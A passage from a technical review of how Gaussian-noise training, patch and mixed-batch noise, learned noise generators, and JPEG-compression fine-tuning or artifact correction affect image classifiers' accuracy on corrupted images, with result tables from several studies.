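An invented example, not meant to model any real network, shows how training on noise can make a classifier worse in fog. Suppose a linear classifier separates two classes using two independent cues. The coarse cue averages +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The fine cue averages +0.5 and −0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The fine cue is weaker but more reliable, because the size of its average is twice its standard deviation, while the coarse cue's is only equal to it.

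The classifier multiplies each cue by a weight, adds the results and chooses a class by the sign of the total. The best weight for a cue is its average divided by its variance. For clean data this gives 1/1 = 1 for the coarse cue and 0.5/0.0625 = 8 for the fine one. Noise with σ = 0.5 adds 0.25 to both variances, so the best weights become 1/1.25 = 0.8 for the coarse cue and 0.5/0.3125 = 1.6 for the fine one. Both weights shrink, as expected from the sensitivity penalty, but the fine cue loses four fifths of its weight and the coarse cue only one fifth.

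Now suppose fog removes the signal from the coarse cue, so that the cue averages 0 for both classes but still varies from image to image with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier's accuracy is Φ(m/s), where m is the average of the weighted total for the correct class and s is its standard deviation. For the noise-trained classifier in fog, m is 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 and s is √(0.8² × 1 + 1.6² × 0.0625) = 0.89, so its accuracy is 81.4%.

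| Test data | Clean-trained accuracy | Noise-trained accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.7% | 96.3% |
| Noise, σ = 0.5 | 86.1% | 89.7% |
| Fog | 96.3% | 81.4% |
| Fog, then noise | 80.7% | 73.6% |

Noise training lowers accuracy by 2.4 points on clean data and raises it by 3.6 on noisy data. In fog it lowers accuracy by 14.9 points, because the classifier relies on a coarse cue that fog makes uninformative. The noise-trained classifier also does worse on images with both fog and noise, even though it trained on the same noise. Its weights are best for noisy images in which the coarse cue is still informative.

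The noise-trained classifier does worse in this example only because fog removes the coarse cue's signal but leaves its variation, which is misleading. If fog removed the variation too, both classifiers would depend entirely on the fine cue and would score 97.7%. Unlike the linear classifier, a neural network could in principle detect noise in an image and weigh the cues accordingly.

### Confining the noise to a patch

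If noise training harms a network by teaching it to discount fine detail, leaving part of each image clean might limit the harm. Gontijo Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019) tested this approach in *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*. For each training image, their method centres a square patch on a random point and cuts off any part that extends past the image's edge. It adds Gaussian noise only inside the patch, with σ drawn uniformly between 0 and a maximum, and clips the resulting values to the usual range.

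On CIFAR-10, the group chose patches 25 pixels wide and σ up to 1.0, ten times the maximum it chose for noise over the whole image. Such a patch covers about two fifths of the image on average. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the program also varied the patch width, up to 250 pixels, so the patch sometimes covered nearly all of a 224-pixel image.

The mCE scores in the table below use the ordinary Wide ResNet as the reference for CIFAR-10 and an ordinary ResNet-50 for both ImageNet models, instead of AlexNet. The ImageNet scores cover twelve corruptions, without the benchmark's extra JPEG compression.

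| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | mCE | Non-noise score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 96.2% | 100 | 100 |
| | Full-image noise | 94.1% | 88.7 | 99.5 |
| | Patch noise | 96.6% | 79.7 | 85.8 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Ordinary | 76.4% | 100 | 100 |
| | Full-image noise | 75.6% | 89.8 | 99.1 |
| | Patch noise | 76.0% | 87.2 | 96.9 |
| ResNet-200, ImageNet | Ordinary | 78.6% | 88.1 | 88.3 |
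| | Full-image noise | 78.7% | 79.5 | 88.1 |
| | Patch noise | 78.7% | 73.6 | 81.8 |

Full-image noise lowered mCE by about ten points on each network but barely changed the non-noise score. Patch noise improved both. On ResNet-50 the non-noise gain was only about three points, and clean accuracy fell slightly, so the claim in the title holds better for the other two networks. Patch noise also removed the losses on fog and contrast. With full-image noise, ResNet-50 made 7.3% more errors than the ordinary network on fog and 5.1% more on contrast, while with patch noise it made 2.2% and 4.4% fewer.

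The group's method for choosing settings favours patch noise. It picked the network most robust to Gaussian noise among those that reached a minimum clean accuracy or, if none did, the one with the highest clean accuracy. Full-image noise missed the minimum on ResNet-50 and the Wide ResNet, so its scores there come from mild noise chosen to preserve clean accuracy. Stronger noise might have transferred better while lowering clean accuracy more. On ResNet-200, where the group also reported σ up to 0.2, the non-noise score improved from 88.1 to 87.4, still well above 81.8.

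Gontijo Lopes and colleagues repeated the frequency tests on their own networks. Training with full-image noise led the early layers to filter out fine detail. With patch noise, those layers kept more of it, and the final predictions still remained fairly stable when high frequencies changed. On test images reduced to their high frequencies, the patch-trained network did about as well as an ordinary one, while the network trained on full-image noise did worse. This fits the idea that the network keeps using fine detail because the area outside the patch is clean.

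Training on ImageNet pictures repainted in the style of artworks protected better than noise patches against corruptions other than noise. The group compared the two methods at settings chosen to give both an mCE (relative to AlexNet) of 69.3 on the published benchmark. On the non-noise corruptions, training on repainted images scored 69.9 and training with noise patches scored 71.8, where lower is better. Clean accuracy was a point higher with noise patches.

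### Clean images in the training batch

Keeping some whole images clean has a similar effect. Kireev and colleagues compared Gaussian-noise training with adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They used an 18-layer ResNet and searched for the best strength of each method. Adding noise to every training image, with σ fixed at 0.05, lowered average accuracy on the digital and weather corruptions. They report that adversarial training improved accuracy on all four groups of corruptions.

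The table averages their accuracies for individual corruptions by group, in percent. It includes a network trained with noise of σ = 0.1 in only half the images.

| Corruptions | Ordinary training | Noise in all images | Noise in half the images | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 52.9 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 81.6 |
| Blur | 74.8 | 75.7 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| Digital | 79.2 | 78.7 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
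| Weather | 86.3 | 83.9 | 85.8 | 85.8 |
| Fog alone | 88.5 | 71.5 | 78.7 | 77.5 |
| Contrast alone | 76.4 | 58.4 | 66.3 | 63.5 |

Adversarial training did not quite improve average accuracy on the weather corruptions. It raised accuracy on snow and frost but lowered it by 11 points on fog. It also lowered accuracy by 13 points on contrast, one of the digital corruptions. Gaussian-noise training does about as well as adversarial training once half the training images are clean. Both average about 84% on the twelve non-noise corruptions, against 80% for ordinary training. Much of the harm from adding noise to every image therefore comes from the lack of clean ones.

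Kireev and colleagues attribute this to the network's tendency to adapt to one strength of noise. In a space with thousands of dimensions, Gaussian noise with a fixed σ almost always moves an image by nearly the same distance. Training minimises the average loss at that distance, which doesn't guarantee a low loss closer to the clean image. In their experiment, a network trained with σ = 0.05 noise on every image had its lowest loss near that σ and a higher loss on cleaner images. Adversarial training instead minimises the highest loss anywhere within a given distance of the clean image. The distance that worked best was 0.1, whereas noise with σ = 0.05 moves an image by about 2.8.

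The problem was worse on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes. Adding noise to every training image gave 46.7% average accuracy on corruptions, below the 47.5% of ordinary training, even though the search had selected the weakest noise tried, σ = 0.001. Adding noise to half the images gave 55.2%, but clean accuracy fell from 86.6% to 83.8%. Rusak and colleagues, who found stronger transfer in 2020, had also mixed noisy and clean images. Ford and colleagues' method falls between the two approaches because it draws σ from zero upwards, which leaves some images nearly clean.

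In Kireev and colleagues' tests, including clean images in training reduced the losses on fog and contrast but did not remove them. With adversarial training, accuracy on fog fell as the permitted distance grew, from 88.5% at 0 to 86.7% at 0.01, 77.5% at 0.1 and 54.1% at 1. Average accuracy over all corruptions peaked at 0.1, so choosing the distance by that average lowered accuracy on fog by 11 points.

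## Tuned Gaussian noise on the ImageNet-C benchmark

Kireev and colleagues found that noise training works better when half the images stay clean. Rusak and colleagues had already trained networks this way in 2020, and their results are the strongest evidence for noise augmentation. They argue that training on Gaussian noise generalizes well to blur, weather and digital corruptions, as long as developers tune the strength of the noise.

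### The training recipe

The group fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, adding noise to half of the images in each batch of 70. The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, started at 0.001, the final value from the original training. When the network stopped improving, the group divided the rate by ten and continued training, which helped considerably. Training took between 30 and 90 passes through the data, much more than the term "fine-tuning" suggests.

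Unlike earlier researchers, the group treated σ as a setting to tune. It trained separate networks at fixed values of σ from 0.08 to 0.7. For other networks, it drew σ for each image from a set of values. It also trained one network on speckle noise, which is stronger in the bright parts of an image. Speckle noise is not among the benchmark's 15 test corruptions, so this network was not trained on any of them.

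The table gives accuracies in percent from *Increasing the robustness of DNNs against image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020), a preprint of the same study. The mixture draws σ from the benchmark's five strengths of Gaussian noise (0.08 to 0.38). The last two rows are for rival methods. The first trains on ImageNet pictures rendered in the style of artworks, and the second, AugMix, blends several randomly altered copies of each image.

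| Training of ResNet-50 | Clean | All of ImageNet-C | Without noise types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 39.2 | 42.3 |
| Speckle noise | 75.8 | 46.4 | 44.5 |
| Gaussian noise, mixture of σ | 76.1 | 49.2 | 45.2 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.9 | 49.4 | 47.1 |
| Repainted images | 74.6 | 45.2 | 46.6 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 48.3 | 50.4 |

Noise with σ = 0.5 raised accuracy on the twelve non-noise corruptions by 4.8 points and lowered accuracy on clean images by 0.2 points. The mixture did almost as well on the whole benchmark but raised non-noise accuracy by only 2.9 points. The non-noise corruptions account for 38% of the total improvement with σ = 0.5 and 23% with the mixture.

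AugMix beat plain Gaussian noise by more than three points on the non-noise corruptions. Rusak and colleagues put its scores in brackets because it uses posterisation, which reduces the number of colour levels and looks similar to JPEG compression. This similarity to the JPEG corruption does not explain AugMix's lead, since AugMix scored 60% on that corruption and the network trained at σ = 0.5 scored 62%. Removing JPEG from the average therefore widens the gap slightly. AugMix did better mainly on motion blur (54% against 43%), zoom blur (49% against 42%) and contrast (51% against 39%). Rusak and colleagues also point out that posterisation could have helped with the light JPEG compression on every benchmark file.

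### How the result depends on σ

For ResNet-50, accuracy peaked at about σ = 0.5, which is stronger than any Gaussian noise in the test. The exact value matters little near the peak. When the group repeated the experiment with Inception v3, raising σ from 0.4 to 0.5 increased accuracy on the whole benchmark only from 49.5% to 50.2%. The best value was also about 0.5 on MNIST-C, a set of corrupted handwritten digits, where noise training raised average accuracy from 86.9% to 92.4%.

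Rusak and colleagues attribute the peak to two opposite failures. If σ is too large, the network adapts to that particular noise and learns little that is useful elsewhere. If σ is too small, the noisy images barely differ from clean ones. The mixture has the second problem because its average σ is only 0.2 and half the batch is clean.

A rough calculation shows how much the noise strength σ changes what a network must learn. Suppose the network has to measure the brightness of a mid-grey area to within 0.05. Averaging n pixels divides the noise by √n, so it needs about (σ/0.05)² pixels. That is fewer than three pixels at σ = 0.08, 13 at σ = 0.18 and 100 at σ = 0.5, though clipping cuts off the largest errors and reduces the last figure to about 50. Three of the five strengths in the mixture therefore leave quite small details readable, while σ = 0.5 forces the network to use larger structures,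 which also survive blur and pixelation. This is an inference from the noise settings, but it fits the frequency tests by Yin and colleagues.

The comparison between a single σ and a mixture is somewhat confounded, because the two also differ in average noise strength. The group tried several sets of σ and found them unnecessary, and even harmful, for non-noise corruptions, but the set for which it reports full scores has no σ above 0.38. A mixture centred on 0.5 would be a fairer comparison.

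The mixture did better on noise itself, scoring 67% on the benchmark's Gaussian noise against 58% for σ = 0.5. The group also measured how much Gaussian noise it had to add to an image before the network's answer became wrong. In the median case, the length of the noise vector was 39 for the ordinary network, 75 for the one trained at σ = 0.5 and 130 for the mixture. Noise at σ = 0.5 has a length of about 135 after clipping, so the network trained at that strength often failed on much weaker noise than it was trained on. Kireev and colleagues later described the same tendency to adapt to one strength. The figures for uniform noise were nearly identical (39, 75 and 131), so the protection against Gaussian noise carried over fully to uniform noise.

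The group chose σ = 0.5 by its accuracy on ImageNet-C, although Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four extra corruptions for tuning. It compared only a few values on many test images, so luck can hardly explain a gain of five points. But 0.5 is the best strength for this collection of corruptions, and a developer whose images are degraded more by fog than by blur might do better with another value.

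### Which corruptions gain, and whether fog still loses

The average combines very different results for individual corruptions. The table below shows accuracies (in percent, rounded to whole numbers) from *Appendix to Increasing the robustness of DNNs against image corruptions*.

| Corruption | Ordinary | Mixture of σ | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frosted glass | 27 | 33 | 38 |
| Pixelation | 45 | 50 | 55 |
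| JPEG compression | 53 | 60 | 62 |
| Defocus blur | 39 | 43 | 47 |
| Zoom blur | 36 | 37 | 42 |
| Frost | 38 | 42 | 44 |
| Elastic distortion | 45 | 48 | 50 |
| Motion blur | 39 | 41 | 43 |
| Snow | 33 | 34 | 35 |
| Brightness | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| Contrast | 39 | 41 | 39 |
| Fog | 46 | 45 | 44 |

Frosted glass, pixelation, JPEG compression and defocus blur account for nearly two thirds of the gain on non-noise corruptions at σ = 0.5, and all four damage fine detail, as noise does. The average gain on the weather corruptions was only 1.5 points, most of it from frost.

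Accuracy on fog still falls by about two points, and accuracy on contrast does not change. Ford and colleagues measured larger losses, of about six points, but the difference may come partly from the test files. Rusak and colleagues used the published JPEG files, on which Ford's network lost almost nothing on either corruption. Those files may have hidden losses in both networks, but Rusak's group did not repeat its tests on uncompressed images.

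Noise training had the opposite effect on foggy handwritten digits, raising accuracy from 50% to 91%, so Gaussian noise does not always reduce accuracy in fog. A digit is a few thick strokes on a plain background, and its coarse shape may be enough to identify it through haze. An ImageNet classifier has to separate 1,000 classes, many of which differ in texture.

### Training against a noise generator

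Gaussian noise is one of many kinds of noise that change each pixel independently. Rusak and colleagues asked whether training on the most harmful noise of this kind would make a network more robust. Their method, adversarial noise training, uses a second network, called the generator, to find that noise. Unlike the attacker in ordinary adversarial training, the generator never receives the image. It learns a noise distribution, and the method draws random samples from that distribution for any image.

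The classifier has weights θ and the generator has weights φ. They pull the same loss in opposite directions:

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\; \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_\phi} \big[\, L\big(f_\theta(\mathrm{clip}(x+\delta)),\, y\big) \,\big], \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_2=\varepsilon$$

Without the condition on the right, the generator could raise the classifier's loss just by making the noise stronger. The group fixed the length ε at 135, which matches clipped Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5. Training then proceeds as follows.

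1. The generator receives Gaussian random numbers and transforms them. It starts out passing them through almost unchanged, so its first output is Gaussian noise.
2. The program scales that output to the required length, adds it to training images and adjusts φ to increase the classifier's loss.
3. The classifier then trains on a batch in which 50% of the images are clean, 30% carry noise from the current generator and 20% carry noise from earlier ones. The program saves copies of the generator for this purpose.
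4. The two networks continue to take turns. After every third of a pass through the data, a new generator starts from scratch against the current classifier, so that the search does not settle on one mediocre kind of noise. The group calls this step crucial.

The basic generator has four layers of 1×1 kernels, so it computes the noise for each pixel without using neighbouring pixels. Replacing one layer with 3×3 kernels lets neighbouring pixels share some of their noise, which can form small specks like snowflakes. The group reduced ε to 70 for that version because the extra freedom made the noise more harmful.

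The generator's noise needed a median length of 15.7 to cause an error in the ordinary ResNet-50, compared with 39 for Gaussian noise. Gaussian training at σ = 0.5 raised the length needed for the generator's noise to 31.8, and adversarial noise training raised it to 95.4. The effect on ordinary corruptions was much smaller. The table gives accuracies in percent, and it uses the mean of the rounded scores where the group published no average for the non-noise corruptions.

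| Training | Noise types | Other twelve | Snow | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 58 | 47.1 | 35 | 44 | 39 |
| Generator, 1×1 kernels | 65 | 47.7 | 36 | 44 | 43 |
| The same, without earlier generators | 58 | 46.5 | 34 | 43 | 39 |
| Generator, 3×3 kernels | 64 | 47.0 | 39 | 44 | 41 |
| 1×1 generator and repainted images | 64 | 49.2 | 42 | 49 | 47 |
| 3×3 generator and repainted images | 61 | 50.5 | 48 | 55 | 49 |

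The 1×1 generator scored seven points higher than tuned Gaussian noise on the noise corruptions but only 0.6 points higher on the other corruptions, and its procedure is considerably more complicated. The 3×3 version did better on snow, as the group had hoped, but slightly worse overall.

Variety in the noise seems to matter more than difficulty. Without the replay of earlier generators, the advantage over Gaussian noise disappeared. When Rusak and colleagues instead trained a classifier on random draws from the learned noise distributions, it kept nearly all of the advantage (51.1% accuracy on the whole benchmark and 47.3% excluding the noise corruptions). Results for generators of different sizes also support this. A single-layer generator has only 12 weights and can do little more than mix and shift colour values, so its noise stays essentially Gaussian before clipping. It gave 49.5% accuracy,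 about the same as plain Gaussian noise, while generators with two to five layers all reached about 51%.

Adding repainted images turned the small loss on fog into a gain. In this combination, 25% of each batch was clean images, 30% was repainted images and 45% was images with generated noise. With 3×3 kernels, accuracy rose to 55% on fog and 49% on contrast, both well above the ordinary network. With 1×1 kernels, the combination lowered accuracy on clean images to 74.9%. Developers can apparently offset the weak points of noise training by mixing in a different augmentation, which is easier than finding a perfect kind of noise.

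### Why earlier studies found less transfer

Rusak and colleagues offer several reasons why others had found that training on noise helped little with other corruptions. Geirhos and colleagues had used much stronger noise, while Ford and colleagues had used a smaller σ and a different architecture, trained from random weights, and added noise to every image. Only some of these explanations are supported by an experiment.

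Architecture is the easiest explanation to rule out, because the group applied its recipe to Inception v3, the network in Ford's study, and compared the results on the same JPEG files. The percentages below are averages over corruption groups, calculated from the scores in the appendix.

| Inception v3 | Clean | Noise types | Other twelve | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, clean training | 75.9 | 35.2 | 39.4 | 52.4 | 35.9 |
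| Ford, σ up to 0.4 | 74.2 | 38.9 | 43.4 | 52.3 | 35.8 |
| Rusak, before fine-tuning | 77.2 | 40.3 | 42.0 | 42.2 | 41.0 |
| Rusak, σ = 0.4 | 78.1 | 59.9 | 46.9 | 43.3 | 43.0 |
| Rusak, σ = 0.5 | 77.9 | 61.1 | 47.4 | 43.6 | 43.3 |

The recipe clearly works on this architecture, and performance does not drop on fog or contrast. But the disagreement about transfer looks much smaller in these figures than either paper suggests. On the twelve non-noise corruptions, Ford's network gained 4.0 points and Rusak's gained 4.9 at σ = 0.4. On noise, the gains were 3.7 and 19.7 points, and this difference accounts for about four fifths of the gap between the two overall improvements.

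Ford's network gained about 28 points on noise when the test images went straight from memory to the network. It lost most of that gain on the JPEG files, while Rusak's network still had a large gain on them. The reason is unclear. The two results differ mainly on how well noise training protects against noisy images stored as JPEGs, and only slightly on how well it transfers to other corruptions.

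Clean accuracy in Rusak's experiments also rose by 0.9 points at σ = 0.4. Extra training with a lower learning rate could produce such a rise by itself, and a more accurate network usually does a little better on corrupted images too. The tables include no network that received the same extra training on clean images alone, so readers cannot tell how much of the effect came from the noise and how much from the additional training. This matters most for small changes, such as the one-point gain on fog, and less for ResNet-50, whose clean accuracy did not rise.

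There is little evidence on training from random weights. The group tried only one schedule, 120 passes at a high initial learning rate, and got worse results than with fine-tuning, but gives no figures. Another schedule might have done better. The group also did not vary the share of noisy images, so the evidence on that comes from Kireev and colleagues.

Noise strength is the best-supported explanation, because Rusak and colleagues varied σ directly. Ford's σ averaged 0.2, as did the σ of Rusak's mixture, which also transferred less well than σ = 0.5. Noise strength explains the results of Geirhos and colleagues less well. Their strongest noises were extreme, but after correction for the low contrast of their images, five of their eight levels of uniform noise were weaker than σ = 0.5. Excessive strength may partly explain why their networks scored near chance on unfamiliar noise, but Rusak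 and colleagues did not rerun the experiment without the strongest levels.

Architecture can still affect how much noise training helps against other corruptions. Adversarial noise training raised accuracy on non-noise corruptions from 44.0% to 46.8% for DenseNet-121, a smaller network with about eight million weights. ResNet-50 gained almost twice as much.

*Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, a later paper, returns to mixed noise strengths and combines them with consistency regularisation, a penalty for giving different predictions on altered copies of an image. It reports improvements of 4.2 to 18.4% on unfamiliar noise over adversarial training and other augmentations. Its 3.7% improvement across all common corruptions came from combining the method with other augmentations, so it does not show that mixed Gaussian noise alone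 transfers better than a single σ.

### How many training images need to be noisy

Rusak's choice of half a batch leaves open whether fewer noisy images would be enough. Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center varied that share in *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the training images corrupted. They used 45,000 images for training and held back 5,000 to select the best version of each network.

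The study covers Gaussian noise (σ = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5), salt-and-pepper noise (5, 10 and 20% of pixels) and Gaussian blur (standard deviations of 0.5, 1 and 2 pixels). It trained each network on one corruption at one strength for 100 passes through the data, then tested it on clean images and on images with the corruption it was trained on, at the same strength. It repeated every setting ten times with different random choices, which few studies of this kind do.

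Corrupting a small share of the training images was enough to make the network much more accurate on corrupted test images. A network trained only on clean images correctly classified about 25% of test images with salt-and-pepper noise on 20% of their pixels. Corrupting 10 to 20% of the training images (10% is 4,500 images) raised this to about 91% and lowered accuracy on clean images from about 92% to 91% at most. For the strongest blur, corrupting the same share raised accuracy from about 20% to more than 80%. For Gaussian noise, accuracy improved greatly with 5% of the training images corrupted and changed little beyond 10%.

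As the share of noisy images grew, clean accuracy stayed fairly stable with σ = 0.1 but declined with σ = 0.3 and 0.5. Strong blur reduced clean accuracy more when it covered most of the training set. These results support keeping clean images in the batch, and they suggest that developers who expect one known corruption can keep most of their images clean.

Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues recommend σ = 0.1 or 0.3 as the best balance, but their experiment cannot show which σ is best for general use. They tested the network trained at σ = 0.1 on noise of that strength, and the one trained at σ = 0.5 on noise five times as strong. The second network's accuracy may be lower only because its test was harder. Comparing the training strengths would require testing all the networks on the same noisy images.

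The study also did not test transfer. Each network was tested only on corruptions and strengths included in its training, so the result does not show whether 10% noisy images would produce the gains on blur and pixelation that Rusak and colleagues obtained with 50%. A network may need only a few examples to learn to handle a familiar corruption, but many more to become less reliant on fine detail in general. An experiment that varied the share of noisy images in ImageNet training and measured accuracy on corruptions other than noise could settle this.

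## Training on JPEG-compressed images

Unlike Gaussian noise, which is random, JPEG compression always removes the same detail from the same image at the same settings. A network trained on compressed images can therefore learn a regular kind of damage. In experiments, this training helps a great deal with strongly compressed test images, but there is much less evidence that it helps with anything else.

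### How JPEG discards detail

Luo, Talebi and colleagues (2020), in *The Rate-Distortion-Accuracy Tradeoff*, describe the steps that turn a colour photograph into a JPEG file.

1. The encoder converts the red, green and blue values of each pixel into one brightness value and two colour values.
2. It may then shrink the two colour channels by replacing each square of 2×2 pixels with its average. People see fine differences in colour less well than fine differences in brightness, so they rarely notice.
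3. It divides each channel into blocks of 8×8 pixels.
4. A discrete cosine transform rewrites the 64 values in a block as 64 coefficients. Each coefficient gives the strength of one wave pattern, from a flat tone (the block's average) to a fine checkerboard.
5. The encoder divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. The step sizes come from two tables, one for brightness and one for colour, which generally have larger steps for finer patterns.
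6. A lossless code packs the whole numbers into the file. Rounding produces long runs of zeros, which take up very little space.

To display the image, the decoder multiplies each number by its step size and reverses the other operations. Apart from the shrinking of the colour channels, nearly all the loss comes from rounding. A coefficient z with step size q comes back as

$$\hat{z} = q \cdot \mathrm{round}(z/q)$$

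so the error is at most half a step. The quality factor scales the step sizes. In the usual software, quality 50 leaves the tables unchanged and quality 10 multiplies every step by five, up to a limit of 255. The table follows a coefficient of 37 whose base step is 16.

| Quality factor | Step size | Stored number | Restored coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 3 | 12 | 36 |
| 50 | 16 | 2 | 32 |
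| 20 | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| 10 | 80 | 0 | 0 |

Quality 20 restores this coefficient more accurately than quality 50, but only because 37 happens to be close to 40. At quality 10, 37/80 is less than one half, so the stored number rounds to zero and the pattern disappears from the block.

Fur, grass and fabric produce many small coefficients, and strong compression sets most of them to zero. Compression also rounds each block's average brightness. The coefficient that stores it is eight times the average, and its step in the standard table is 16, which rises to 80 at quality 10, so the block's average can only take values ten grey levels apart. Because the encoder rounds each block separately, a smooth sky can turn into flat squares with visible edges between them. The classifier therefore receives an image with false edges and less of the original texture. The lost texture matters because networks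 can classify many ImageNet pictures from fine detail alone, as Yin and colleagues showed.

### Three remedies compared

Ehrlich, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing and Mitigating JPEG Compression Defects in Deep Learning*, tested nine ImageNet classifiers (three ResNets, two ResNeXts, VGG-19, Inception v3, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B3), four networks that locate or outline objects, and seven that label every pixel. They compressed the test images at quality factors from 10 to 90 and compared three remedies with doing nothing.

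Fine-tuning is the simplest form of compression augmentation. The group trained each classifier for another 200 passes through the data, compressing every image at a random JPEG quality between 10 and 90. It included no clean images, unlike Rusak and colleagues, who included them when training on Gaussian noise.

Artifact correction uses a second network, trained to restore compressed images, to clean up each image before classification, and leaves the classifier unchanged. Older correction networks needed a separate version for every quality factor, which is impractical because a JPEG file does not record the factor. The group used a newer network that handles all quality factors.

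The group's own method, task-targeted artifact correction, trains the correction network further for the benefit of a particular classifier. With f for the classifier, J for compression at quality q and A for the correction network with weights φ, it minimises

$$\lVert f(x) - f\big(A_\varphi(J_q(x))\big) \rVert_1$$

This is the total difference between the classifier's raw outputs on the original image and on the corrected one. Training changes only φ, whereas other methods train the classifier itself to match its clean-image features. The method needs no labels because the target is the classifier's output on the original image.

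The table averages the group's published scores over the nine classifiers. Each entry is the change, in percentage points, from the original classifiers' average accuracy of 75.8% on images without added compression.

| Quality factor | No remedy | Fine-tuning | Off-the-shelf correction | Task-targeted correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10.7 | −3.2 | −9.0 | −4.6 |
| 20 | −4.0 | −0.7 | −3.5 | −1.7 |
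| 30 | −2.3 | −0.2 | −1.9 | −0.9 |
| 40 | −1.5 | +0.1 | −1.2 | −0.5 |
| 50 | −1.1 | +0.2 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| 60 | −0.7 | +0.2 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| 70 | −0.5 | +0.3 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| 80 | −0.2 | +0.4 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| 90 | 0.0 | +0.4 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

Without fine-tuning or correction, the classifiers lost little accuracy until compression became strong. At quality 10, the drop ranged from 6.7 points for EfficientNet-B3 to 14.2 for VGG-19. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 75.3% to 63.4%. Fine-tuning raised it to 73.2%, task-targeted correction to 70.5%, and off-the-shelf correction to 66.9%.

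Fine-tuning was the best remedy for most classifiers, but task-targeted correction gave EfficientNet-B3 higher accuracy at every quality factor. Ehrlich and colleagues also name MobileNetV2 as an exception, but in their results fine-tuning always did at least as well as task-targeted correction for that model.

The small gains at high quality factors may come from extra training, since compression had caused almost no loss there. The fine-tuned networks had trained for 200 more passes than the originals, and the study did not give any network the same extra training on clean images for comparison. The extra training may also explain some of the improvement at low quality factors, though it can hardly account for seven points at quality 10.

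Reich, Hahn and colleagues (2024), in *A Perspective on Deep Vision Performance with Standard Image and Video Codecs*, found larger losses from mild compression than Ehrlich's group did. Their untreated ResNet-50 lost 3.1% at quality 80 and 1.9% at quality 90, while Ehrlich's lost 0.2 points at quality 80 and nothing at quality 90. Under strong compression, the accuracy of Swin-B, a transformer network, fell from about 83% to below 20%. One likely reason for the difference between the two groups' results is that Reich's group shrank and cropped each image to 224 pixels before compressing it, while Ehrlich's compressed the full-size image first. Shrinking a compressed photograph averages away some of the damage. The two groups also used differently trained networks, so the order may not explain the whole difference. Even so, a developer who trains on compressed images should compress them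 at the same size as the images that will be compressed in use.

### The cost on clean images and the choice of remedy

Ehrlich and colleagues warn that fine-tuning reduces accuracy on uncompressed images, but they give no score for the fine-tuned classifiers on such images. In the closest test, at JPEG quality 90, seven of the nine fine-tuned classifiers scored higher than the original networks did on clean images. MobileNetV2 scored 0.2 points lower and EfficientNet-B3 1.2 points lower. The loss of accuracy therefore seems small, at least when training starts from a trained network.

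Training from random weights may reduce accuracy more. In *JPEG Inspired Deep Learning*, Salamah, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-18 and a DenseNet-121 on four fairly small collections of images of birds, dogs, flowers and pets. They compressed each training image at a random quality factor and tested three ranges of quality factors. Accuracy on ordinary images fell in 16 of the 24 comparisons and rose in eight. The average loss was 1.1 points with quality factors from 1 to 50, and 0.3 to 0.4 points with the two ranges that extended to 100. Repeated runs sometimes differed by more than a point, so the smaller changes mean little.

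Fine-tuning improved all seven of Ehrlich's pixel-labelling networks at quality 10, but at quality 90 all seven did worse with it than with no remedy. It worked better for object detection. At quality 10, compression lowered the standard score of Faster R-CNN, a common detector, from 35.4 to 20.4. Fine-tuning raised the score to 29.1, and task-targeted correction raised it to 31.4.

Ehrlich and colleagues recommend fine-tuning to developers who have enough labelled images and do not need to preserve results on uncompressed ones. They recommend correction where labels are scarce, retraining is impractical or results on uncompressed images must stay the same. A program can recognise an uncompressed file by its type and skip the correction, which leaves the classifier's output unchanged. It cannot use file type to skip a lightly compressed JPEG, but the average loss from correction at quality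 90 was only 0.2 points.

Correction slows classification because every compressed image has to pass through a second network, but developers may be able to reuse that network with another classifier. With a correction network that the group had trained for ResNet-18, ResNet-101 reached an accuracy of 71.8% at quality 10, compared with 73.0% with one trained for ResNet-101 and 66.1% with no correction.

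### Other quality factors, codecs and corruptions

Ehrlich's fine-tuned classifiers were trained and tested on the same range of quality factors, so their scores do not show how they perform outside it. None of the studies discussed here tests a JPEG-trained object classifier on a range of quality factors it was not trained on. The same quality factor can also discard different details in different programs. Luo and colleagues note that most software comes with default step tables, but the format allows others.

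The closest evidence comes from Ehrlich and colleagues' separate tests of two networks that detect computer-generated images. Both networks' original training included slight JPEG augmentation. The first was nearly perfect on clean images and scored 97.6% at JPEG quality 30 and 91.1% at quality 20, but only 54.3% at quality 10, where guessing would give 50%. Fine-tuning with quality factors from 10 to 90 raised its score at quality 10 to 89.7%. The second network fell from 93.8% on clean images to 53.3% even at quality 90, and fine-tuning raised that score only to 59.4%.

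Slight JPEG augmentation evidently does not guarantee protection against even mild compression, let alone strong compression. The result gives developers a reason to test at the quality factors they expect. It is weak evidence about ordinary object classifiers, though, because detectors of generated images may depend on faint traces left by the image generator, which compression can erase while leaving a dog in the image recognisable.

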